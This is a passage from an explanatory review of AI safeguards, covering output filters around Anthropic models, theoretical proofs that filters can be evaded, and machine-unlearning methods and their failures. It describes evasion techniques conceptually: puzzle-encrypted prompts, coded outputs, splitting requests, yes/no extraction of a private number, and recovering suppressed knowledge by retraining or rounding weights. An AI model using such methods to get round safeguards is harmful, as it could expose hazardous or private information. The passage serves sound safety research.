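Evading a filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer difficult science questions in the disguised forms that two of the attacks used. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Someone who can't check the answers would have trouble using them. A more capable model may lose less accuracy, though, which would weaken this protection.

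### A filter around a current model

Biology is a much broader target for a filter than help with weapons, and harmless and dangerous work in it can look the same. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom, and making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives these examples and explains why the company released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that blocked almost all questions about biology. The model could have given significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and refining the filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

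When the filter blocks a question, a less capable model answers it, so a wrong block is less disruptive than a refusal. In August Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts and retrained it, which cut switches to the weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. Questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional biologists can't use Fable 5 for much of their work. The 85% figure is a relative reduction, and it doesn't measure how many harmless questions the filter still blocks or how many dangerous ones it lets through.

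Some of the wrong blocks are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks anyway, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches nothing dangerous. The company widened this margin for Fable 5. Soon after the release, researchers at Amazon got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its cybersecurity filter. Less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the attack exposed little that wasn't already available. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

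Filters also allow a company to sell different levels of access to the same model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos, which has looser filters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for those models. A vetted biologist can get answers that the public can't, which would be impossible if Anthropic had removed the knowledge from the weights.

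### Can a filter always tell what an output means?

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Some theorists have tried to prove that filters have limits no engineering can overcome, but their conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts with computer programs, which language models often write. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour, such as acting as a virus. So no filter can recognise every harmful program without ever blocking a harmless one. The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not strictly apply to real ones. It also doesn't set a minimum error rate for filters. A developer who accepts that some harmless programs will be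 blocked can block every program the filter can't confirm is harmless.

The paper's next argument applies to outputs of limited length. Suppose a model can produce only four messages: A and B, which are permitted, and C and D, which are forbidden. The user tells the model to write A in place of C, and B in place of D. A filter that checks only the output can't determine whether the user will read A as A or as C. If the rule is to block anything that could carry a forbidden meaning, the filter has to block all four messages. The same reasoning works for any number of messages, because the user can always pair some permitted ones with an equal number of forbidden ones, so such a filter must either allow everything or block everything.

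The proof assumes a model that can apply any code the user gives it, a user who can reverse the code, and a filter that sees only the output. Glukhov and colleagues say the result does not hold for a filter that also sees the request, as Anthropic's newer filter does. The user also needs a practical code. To encode a forbidden text as a particular harmless one, the user would already have to know the forbidden text. Codes that work on any text mostly produce what looks like gibberish, which a filter can block. The argument is therefore much weaker against a filter that reads the whole exchange and can make some mistakes than against one that checks only answers and must never miss anything.

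### When the filter has less computing power than the model

A filter is normally smaller than the model it guards, since otherwise it would add too much to the cost. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this gap can be fatal. They use a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The best-known version asks for

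$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n$$

which means squaring $r$ a total of $t$ times and keeping the remainder after division by $n$. The number $n$ is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who doesn't know them has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. The person who made the puzzle can take a shortcut.

With $r = 2$, $t = 10$ and $n = 77$, the solver squares ten times and gets 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can replace the exponent $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, so the maker gets the same answer from $2^4 = 16$. Real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long and far more squarings.

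In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key, and hides the encrypted request and the puzzle in the apparently random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and read the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model does not, so it cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one.

The proof shows that such a model can exist, but it doesn't show that any commercial model is one. Ball and colleagues built theirs to look for hidden puzzles. They admit that its behaviour is contrived, but answer that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. Their proof also covers only filters without access to the model's internals. Anthropic's probe reads the guarded model's internal activity, so it can use work that the model has already done, including any decoding.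 The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the probe, although this doesn't mean the probe is secure.

Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on output filters that holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It applies where harm is hard to recognise, as in a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. They say that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. It is easy to tell whether a reply contains Nora's phone number in ordinary digits, but it may not be easy to tell whether a research plan would help someone build a weapon.

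These proofs show that some attacker could defeat some filter, not how often an ordinary user will get blocked content. The attacker has to construct codes or puzzles and find a model that will decode them. Most people type a question, perhaps rephrase it once or twice, and give up, so the measured rates of success and wrongful refusal are much better evidence for them. The proofs matter more when one success is enough to do serious damage, or when a developer promises that nobody can get the material.

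### Harmless pieces

A user can get around a filter without cryptography by splitting a request into parts. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the user can ask for harmless components in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. Each answer is acceptable on its own, so a filter that checks one conversation at a time has nothing to block.

A user could extract Nora's phone number even from a chatbot that may say only "yes" or "no" about it. The user asks whether the seven digits, read as one number, are above 5,000,000, and then keeps halving the range that remains. There are ten million possibilities, so 24 questions are always enough to find the number, though no answer contains any of its digits. A filter that checks requests could stop this by blocking any question about a private person's phone number. The method also requires the model to answer all 24 questions correctly,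 which it may fail to do even if it can recite the number.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to know how the pieces fit together. For example, a model that supplies the letters of the alphabet has not revealed a secret, because the user would already need to know the secret to arrange the letters. The danger is greatest when a user knows the overall plan but lacks a few parts. The researchers recommend treating this as a computer security problem, controlling who has access to what, and monitoring users. A developer who compares a user's conversations over time can notice some combinations, but not if the user has several accounts or gets one of the pieces from a library.

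### Working out a hidden name

A reader can sometimes uncover what a filter blocks, without planning to, by combining the chatbot's answer with a public record. Suppose a novelist writes under a pen name, and a developer has agreed that its chatbot will not reveal who she is. The filter blocks her real name in any answer about the novels. When a reader asks about the author's life, the chatbot names the small town where she lived and says she was its mayor in 1987. The town's website lists its mayors, so the reader finds her name within a minute.

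The town, the year and the office together identify one person, but any two of them leave some doubt. The town and year fit several thousand residents, the office and year fit every mayor in the country at the time, and the town and office might fit a dozen people. To protect her, a filter would have to block whichever fact the reader learned last, and it can't detect which one that is if the reader got the other two from a newspaper.

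A model can also reveal suppressed facts when nobody is trying to evade a safeguard. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used invented authors, including a Taiwanese writer of books on leadership. The model was supposed to conceal that her father was a civil engineer, but it gave his profession when a question described her without naming her. On indirect questions like this, a filter that checked only the question reduced leaks by 11.2%, and a method that altered the model's weights reduced them by 6.7%.

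Kim and colleagues reduced leaks by 69.2% with a system that checks a draft of the model's answer. A search program compares the question and the draft with a stored list of forbidden facts and picks out the closest entries. A specially trained add-on to the model then decides whether the draft reveals any of them and, if so, rewrites it. The developer can protect a new fact by adding it to the list, without further training. However, all the facts they tested were simple statements about invented people.

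A filter that blocks by meaning also creates a privacy risk, because it has to keep the fact in a form it can interpret. A blocklist can hold a fingerprint of Nora's number instead of the number itself, but an ordinary fingerprint changes completely when the wording changes, so it can't catch paraphrases. The system that Kim and colleagues built keeps the facts in a readable list. Anthropic's classifiers keep them less directly, in written rules and in weights trained on examples of forbidden answers. Somebody first had to produce those examples, and the company then has to guard them.

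A filter that masks all phone numbers, the kind of general rule that the CNIL prefers, contains no information about Nora. But a filter that lists only the novelist's real name would not catch the answer about the mayor. To protect her, the developer would have to add the town, the office, the year and every other detail that could identify her in combination. The resulting list would contain more information about her than the chatbot was likely to reveal.

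## Does unlearning remove knowledge from a trained model?

Unlearning mostly doesn't remove knowledge from a trained model. The common methods make the model much less likely to produce the targeted material, but researchers have repeatedly recovered it, sometimes just by storing the weights at lower precision. The most convincing exception is close to training a new model and takes most of the compute that would require.

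### How the main methods work

Ordinary training shifts the weights to make each next token more probable. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, does the reverse with the forget set. In the notation of Ren and colleagues, the developer adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

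Here $x$ is the beginning of a text in the forget set $F$, $y$ is its continuation, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives that continuation, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $F$. For Nora Vance, $x$ could be "Nora Vance, tel." and $y$ her phone number.

The trouble is that a logarithm has no lowest value. Cutting the number's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million counts for as much as cutting it from certainty to one in a thousand, so the training keeps pushing long after anyone could get the number out. Each push also moves weights that the model needs for other things. Developers therefore usually add a term that holds the model steady on a retain set:

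$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}$$

The retain term can be the ordinary training loss on the retain set or a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions. With the first option, the method is known as gradient difference. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the retain term.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the push fade as it succeeds. It compares the probability the model now gives a continuation with the probability the original model gave it. If $r$ is the first divided by the second, NPO minimises

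$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The slope of this formula shows that NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies the push by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start, $r$ and the multiplier are both 1. With $\beta = 1$, once the model gives Nora's number a hundredth of its original probability, the multiplier is about 0.02, so training barely lowers that probability any further. A smaller $\beta$ makes the push fade more slowly.

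Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes as it processes a text. It comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. RMU picks a random direction $u$ and minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{F}\left\|M(x) - c\,u\right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\left\|M(x) - M_0(x)\right\|^2$$

where $M(x)$ is the altered model's activations at one layer, $M_0(x)$ is the original model's, $R$ is the retain set, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are numbers the developer chooses. The first half drags the activations for forget-set text towards the same meaningless point. The second half keeps them where they were for everything else. Later layers then have nothing sensible to work with when the forbidden topic comes up, and the model tends to produce gibberish.

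An early version of the method, called CUT, used a more meaningful direction. It subtracted the activations for "You are an expert at bioterrorism" from those for "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and pushed the model towards the novice.

Ren and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal and RMU as suppression. This describes what the methods are meant to do, but their effects differed much less in the tests below.

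### "Who's Harry Potter?"

In the best-known early attempt, *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Microsoft researchers Eldan and Russinovich tried to make Meta's Llama 2 7B forget the Harry Potter books. Their method took about one GPU-hour (one graphics chip running for an hour), compared with 184,000 GPU-hours to train the original model.

They rejected plain gradient ascent because most of the words in a novel have little to do with its story. If a character says "Hello. My name is Harry", penalising the last word mostly teaches the model that names don't follow "my name is". And if the model loses "Ron" as the name of Harry's best friend, it will just say "Hermione". They wanted to give it a harmless alternative, namely the word that a model which had never read the books would have predicted. They estimated those words like this:

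1. Train a copy of the model further on the books. The tokens it now favours more strongly than before are probably tied to the story.
2. Have GPT-4 list names and phrases peculiar to the books and suggest bland replacements. Hogwarts became "Mystic Academy" and Quidditch became "Skyball". The list came to about 1,500 entries.
3. Put the replacements into the text, record what the original model predicts next at each position, and mark down the tokens found in step 1.
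4. Fine-tune the original model on the real text of the books, with these bland predictions as the correct answers.

After 120 training steps, the probability of "magic" following "Harry Potter studies" had dropped from 22% to practically zero. The model now completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon". Its scores on common benchmarks hardly changed. Eldan and Russinovich concluded that they had effectively erased the model's ability to recall the books, though they expected the technique to work less well on non-fiction.

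They also published the model and invited people to look for remnants. Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, found some using ten prompts on a 2019 iMac. Two of the replies named Harry Potter, and one of these said that "muggle" comes from the Harry Potter series "by Terry Pratchett". Another reply attributed the word to "the harry harris series by jasper fforde". The model got the author wrong but could still connect "muggle" to Harry Potter, so the fine-tuning clearly had some effect but fell well short of erasing the books.

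Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, tested the same model more systematically. Eldan and Russinovich had measured "familiarity", GPT-4's rating of how well the model's continuations of passages fitted the Harry Potter world. The unlearned model scored 77% lower than the original on this measure. But using terms from the books raises a model's familiarity score, and the fine-tuning had trained the unlearned model to avoid exactly those terms. When Lynch and colleagues asked trivia questions instead, the two models scored nearly the same, and the unlearned model did slightly better on short-answer questions. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity could pick the right answer to easy questions equally well for both.

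Prompting in other languages gave mixed results. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that questions in Russian easily elicited Harry Potter facts, such as who Dumbledore is, from a model after unlearning. Lynch and colleagues translated their familiarity prompts into Russian and Spanish and found that the unlearned model still did worse than the original, so some of the forgetting had carried over to those languages.

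They also fine-tuned the unlearned model on 8,000 sentences from the first three Harry Potter books, about a tenth of the series' text. This brought its familiarity with the series close to the original model's. The result suggests that the knowledge had survived unlearning, but the model will also have learned some of it from the new sentences. To show that the knowledge had been there all along, researchers would have to recover facts that were not in the new training data.

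### Dangerous knowledge and the 25% score

Most safety researchers want models to forget knowledge about weapons. The standard benchmark for this is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that experts wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. The experts left out questions whose answers would be dangerous and asked about related knowledge instead, such as the components of a cyberweapon. The first version had 4,157 questions. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes a version with about 3,670, more than half of them on cybersecurity.

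Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. Li and colleagues applied CUT to two open models, with these results (all figures are percentages of correct answers):

| Model | Hazardous biology, before and after | Hazardous cybersecurity, before and after | General knowledge, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 65.5 → 29.3 | 42.9 → 24.9 | 58.5 → 57.0 |
| Yi 34B | 76.3 → 30.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

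The earlier methods they tried on Zephyr either left far more hazardous biology knowledge in place or damaged general knowledge much more. To check that the public questions were a fair stand-in for more sensitive ones, they also tested both models on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning.

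A fall to 25% is consistent with ignorance but doesn't prove it. The benchmark takes whichever of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability. A model that retained every answer and systematically avoided it would score 0%, which would reveal that the knowledge was still there. A method that scrambles the activations makes the choice of letter arbitrary, and an arbitrary choice scores about 25% whether the fact is missing from the weights or is still there but no longer affects the answer.

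Li and colleagues knew this and looked for hidden knowledge in two other ways. They trained simple classifiers on the altered models' activations, and the classifiers picked the right answers only slightly more often than chance. They also ran an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to get past a model's safeguards. The attack got answers out of the original Yi model in under 50 steps, but after 2,500 steps the altered model was still producing gibberish. They took this as a sign that the knowledge was gone or at least very hard to reach. The evidence is thin, because the attack used only one prompt from each of two fields, and a classifier that reads activations can't find knowledge that is in the weights but no longer reaches the activations.

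### The relearning test

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided the ambiguity in the Harry Potter fine-tuning by retraining the altered model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others that could not be inferred from the first set.

One of their datasets consists of major events of the 20th century and the years in which they happened. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and knowing this is no help in dating an unrelated event. The test goes as follows:

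1. Split the facts at random into five groups of 157.
2. Apply an unlearning method to all five groups, with the facts written as plain sentences.
3. Retrain the altered model on four of the groups, 628 facts in all, now as multiple-choice questions.
4. Test it on the fifth group, which it has not seen since the unlearning.
5. Put the original model through the same retraining and test, and compare:

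$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{altered model's accuracy on the fifth group after retraining}}{\text{original model's accuracy on the fifth group after retraining}}$$

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the material to be kept fell by no more than 5%. Besides the historical dates, they used questions from a general knowledge test and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method and dataset.

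Retraining could have raised the score either by teaching the model the facts in the fifth group or by undoing whatever was hiding them. If the groups are independent, it can't have taught them, because the 628 retraining facts don't contain or imply the answers. But unlearning had been applied to all five groups at once, and it seems to have taught the model something general, like "don't produce dates for historical events". Training on four groups reversed this, so the facts in the fifth group came back too.

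The argument depends on the facts being independent of one another, so Deeb and Roger also tested invented people with random birth years. After retraining on four groups of these people, a model that had never trained on any of them before answered at most 31.2% of questions about the fifth group correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With real historical dates, a model with a general sense of the period can rule out some options, but this could hardly explain a recovery rate of 88%.

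Making the unlearning more aggressive didn't help much either. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep had fallen to 25%, but retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates.

The one encouraging result also came from the invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. Less than 35% of the original accuracy came back after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, though the recovery rate was still high after RMU. The recovery rate includes lucky guesses, so a model with no knowledge of the birthdays would still reach at least 25%, and the first two methods may have removed nearly everything. Knowledge from a short round of fine-tuning may be easier to remove than knowledge from the original training. If so, benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then try to remove them overstate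 how well unlearning works on the facts people want removed.

A high recovery rate is strong evidence that the knowledge was still there, but a low rate is weaker evidence that it was removed. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact separately, in a different part of the model, in which case recovering four groups of facts would not help recover the fifth. They tried to build such a case by teaching a model invented birthdays, training only the first half of its layers. They then trained only the second half to make the model unlearn some of the birthdays and keep the others. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining raised it to 83%, so the test still detected the hidden knowledge. The test also requires facts that don't overlap, so it can't be used for a general skill such as programming.

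### Rounding the weights

The relearning test requires retraining the model, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that knowledge can return without any training.

Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer digits, so that a model takes up less memory. People do this routinely to run a model on cheaper hardware. With 4 bits per weight, only 16 different values are available for each block of weights, and the program rounds every weight to the nearest one. The distance between neighbouring values is

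$$\Delta = \frac{\text{largest weight in the block}}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $N$ is the number of bits. Suppose the largest weight is 200 (real weights are far smaller, but the arithmetic is the same). With 4 bits, the steps are 25 apart. If unlearning moves a weight from 40 to 43, both round to 50, and the change disappears. With 8 bits, the steps are about 1.6 apart, so 40 becomes 40.6 and 43 becomes 43.8, and the change survives.

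Unlearning is especially exposed to this because developers try to change the weights as little as possible, to avoid damaging everything else. Zhang and colleagues tested it on a model with 7 billion weights that had been fine-tuned on the Harry Potter novels. They gave it passages from the books and scored how closely its continuations matched the real text, with 100 as a perfect match:

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
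|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for drifting from the original | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, with training on the retain set | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

The last row makes the experiment convincing because rounding the weights of a model never trained on the novels had no effect, while rounding an unlearned model's weights restored most of the text. At full precision, the model in the second row looked just like one never trained on the books. Gradient ascent alone seems to have withstood rounding, but that model also scored zero on the questions it was supposed to keep answering.

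With unlearning methods that include some protection for other knowledge, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. These figures cover both news articles and novels. Two more sophisticated rounding methods, which use sample text to adjust the result, gave almost the same results. A developer could test an unlearned model, find nothing wrong, and then release a compressed version that still recites the book.

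Larger changes to the weights are harder to round away, so Zhang and colleagues tried a higher learning rate and applied it only to the parts of the model most involved in the forgotten text. For the NPO model in the table, this lowered the 4-bit score from 66.0 to zero, but it also lowered the score on the material the model was meant to keep, from 53.2 to 43.2. With another method, the model's scores on two tests of truthfulness and factual knowledge fell to nearly zero. Zhang and colleagues describe the fix as very sensitive to its settings.

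### What else disappears

Unlearning tends to leave the targeted knowledge in the model while removing some harmless knowledge. Li and colleagues noticed that CUT had removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security along with the hazardous knowledge, and Lynch and colleagues found that the Harry Potter model had become worse at English mythology. Such losses barely change average scores on a broad benchmark.

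In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) searched for knowledge holes, which they define as sensible questions that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the forget set doesn't contain the answers. To find holes close to the forgotten material, they took keywords from the forget set and had a language model write harmless questions about them. For example, if the forget set explains how to mix two chemicals into a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in a recipe. To find holes further away, they trained another model by trial and error to write questions that the unlearned model would fail, rewarding it most when the unlearned model replied with gibberish.

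The table shows how often each unlearned model's answers received the lowest score, 1 out of 10, from a language model judge. The original models' answers almost never did.

| Method | Harmless questions near the forgotten topic | Questions searched out to make the model fail |
|---|---|---|
| NPO, with a retain set | 31.7% | 82.3% |
| Gradient ascent, random answers and a retain set | 38.5% | 89.4% |
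| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% |
| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for drifting | 75.2% | 89.4% |

People quote the 98.7% figure, but it comes from 75 questions that were left after a search for failures, so it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would see a failure. The first column is more informative. One question the RMU model couldn't answer coherently was how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry, even though its score on a standard test of general knowledge had fallen only from 58.5% to 57.4%.

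Ko and colleagues took a model unlearned with the method in the second row and trained it on the questions it now failed. One version of this repair fixed nearly all the known failures, but the model then gave harmful answers to 90% of the forget-set prompts, up from none. A gentler version kept that to 10%, but a fresh search still found many new failures. They also tried adding the failed questions to the retain set and repeating the unlearning from the start. After three rounds the model gave no harmful answers, but the search still found failures as easily as before.

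These models had 7 billion weights, and larger ones may have more capacity to store closely related facts separately. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of similar holes in models that also process images.

### Teaching a fresh model

Some methods are meant to make relearning harder. RepNoise adds noise to the model's internal representation of the unwanted material, and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights that can change slightly with little effect on the model's behaviour. Neither has held up well against determined attempts at relearning. Deeb and Roger recovered the hidden facts from a RepNoise model after trying enough different training settings.

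In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) suggest why fine-tuning an existing model may never be enough to remove knowledge. They trained a small model on English and Korean text, with Korean as the material to forget, and an ideal comparison model on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions until the two were almost indistinguishable, which is close to perfect unlearning by the usual definition. But when they then trained both models on Korean, the fine-tuned model learned it much faster, because its weights still held much of what it had learned about Korean.

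A third model started from random weights and learned to imitate the outputs of the same English-only teacher, a process called distillation. It learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher did. Distillation seems to pass on the teacher's behavior without the abilities it has but doesn't show.

A developer can apply an ordinary unlearning method, which hides the knowledge, and then distil the resulting model into a fresh one, which never receives it. Lee and colleagues found that adding the distillation step made relearning much slower with all three unlearning methods they tried, and sometimes nearly as slow as in a model trained without the material.

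Training a fresh model is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. If $\theta$ stands for the unlearned model's weights and $N$ for random noise, the damaged weights are

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 1 the developer starts again from random weights. The damaged model is then trained to imitate the undamaged one. More damage makes the forgetting more durable, but the repair requires more computation. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the computation. It also resisted relearning better than RepNoise and SAM after 500 steps of retraining.

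If the same proportion held for Llama 2 7B, this would take between 110,000 and 147,000 GPU-hours, compared with one GPU-hour for "Who's Harry Potter?". That is modestly less than training a new model would take, and the developer would need to label only about 0.01% of the training set instead of sorting all of it. Many developers already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and for them, unlearning before the distillation would add little compute.

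The strongest results come from tiny models, with 100 million weights. Lee and colleagues also tried a milder version on Google's Gemma 2 2B, using WMDP. It made hazardous biology and cybersecurity harder to relearn, but the model's general knowledge score dropped by 4.88%, and some competing methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair, which used text equal to only 0.015% of Gemma's original training data. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that the full method works at the scale of a commercial model.

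Other researchers leave the weights unchanged. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, store the topics to be forgotten as a small set of directions. When a question is close to one of these topics, their system rotates the model's activations away from it. The system does not alter the activations for other questions. Preparing the directions takes one to eleven minutes on a single chip, and the effect survives 4-bit rounding because the system computes the directions from the rounded model.

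They compared it with 12 methods that edit weights and four that don't, using questions about invented authors. Many of the weight-editing methods made the model produce incoherent text or weakened its other abilities. Their method kept the model fluent in every configuration. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, a statistical test did not distinguish its answers from those of a model that had never been trained on those authors. At 5%, the smallest model clearly failed that test.

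Turani and colleagues acknowledge that the forgotten content stays in the weights, and they intend the method for companies that keep their weights private. The method is suppression, and they describe it that way, whereas most earlier unlearning methods were presented as removing knowledge.

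## Does leaving material out of training work better?

Leaving material out of training works better than trying to remove it afterwards, at least for specialised facts. A model that never trained on a subject is much slower to learn it later than a model that has only "unlearned" it. But developers have to find the material before training, and the model can still use it if someone puts it in a prompt. The model may also produce something very similar from the data that remains.

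### Retraining all of a model, or part of it

Researchers call retraining from scratch the "gold standard" of unlearning, but it wastes what the developer spent on the original run, and each later batch of removal requests requires another run. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) add in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* that once a model is in use, its owners often no longer have all of the original training data, so they couldn't repeat the training faithfully even if they could afford to.

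Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a way to retrain only part of a model. They called it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. Divide the training data into separate shards.
2. Train one model on each shard, with no exchange of information between the models.
3. Within each shard, add the data one slice at a time, and save a copy of the model before adding the next slice.
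4. Run every new question through all the models and combine their answers, for instance by majority vote.

Suppose a developer uses 20 shards of 10 slices each, and the tennis club's page with Nora Vance's number is in the fourth slice of the seventh shard. The developer deletes the page, goes back to the copy of the seventh model saved before that slice, and trains it again from there. The other 19 models never trained on the page and can stay as they are. With $S$ shards and $R$ slices, and the same number of passes over the data at every stage, deleting one random page means repeating on average this share of the original training:

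$$\frac{1}{S}\cdot\frac{2R+1}{3R}$$

In this example, the figure is 3.5%. The saving shrinks with more requests. Fifty randomly chosen pages would fall in 18 or 19 of the 20 shards on average, so the developer would have to retrain nearly everything.

SISA removes the listed pages as completely as full retraining does, but it is poorly suited to large language models. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer has to train this way from the start, so nobody can apply it to an existing model such as Llama 3. It is also very expensive for models that large. Each of the 20 models learns from a twentieth of the data, and *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes the result as an ensemble of weak learners. Such an ensemble may be good enough to sort pictures into cats and dogs, but a chatbot needs a vast amount of text to become fluent, and it would have to run all 20 models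 for every token it wrote.

### Filtering out dangerous biology

A developer that knows in advance what it doesn't want can filter the training data once and avoid retraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran a large public test of this. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their filter has two stages:

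1. A program checks each document against a list of technical terms, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in. About 92% passed at this point.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, scores the rest and removes those above a threshold.

The second stage, a classifier, keeps harmless documents that the word list would remove for containing words like "pathogen". In the main phase of training, the researchers used only the word list, which removed 8.42% of the documents. They compared both settings in a shorter final phase, where the word list alone removed 9.36% of the documents and the word list with the classifier removed 4.96%. Running the whole filter took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

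The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on subjects outside biology. On hazardous biology, they scored no better than chance when the test rated each possible answer separately. Their scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology also fell, but less than with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal activity on forbidden topics. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% on the biology part of WMDP, so a score above chance (25%) doesn't prove that a model knows any biology. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

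The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text to try to teach them the missing material. The models remained resistant throughout this attack, which ran for 10,000 steps and took 17 hours on two chips. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, one such safeguard, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology.

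O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very many, because anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect getting good training material to be harder. That is plausible, but their attack used a ready-made collection, so it doesn't measure how hard it would be for an attacker to assemble one.

The filter gave no protection when the missing facts were in the prompt. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, and an agent with web search could find such abstracts itself. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences worked when attackers both supplied the abstract and fine-tuned the model.

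Filtering also seems to work better for some targets than others. In other researchers' experiments, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can learn from almost any part of its training data. Nora's phone number is clearly a precise fact of this kind.

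### What the companies report

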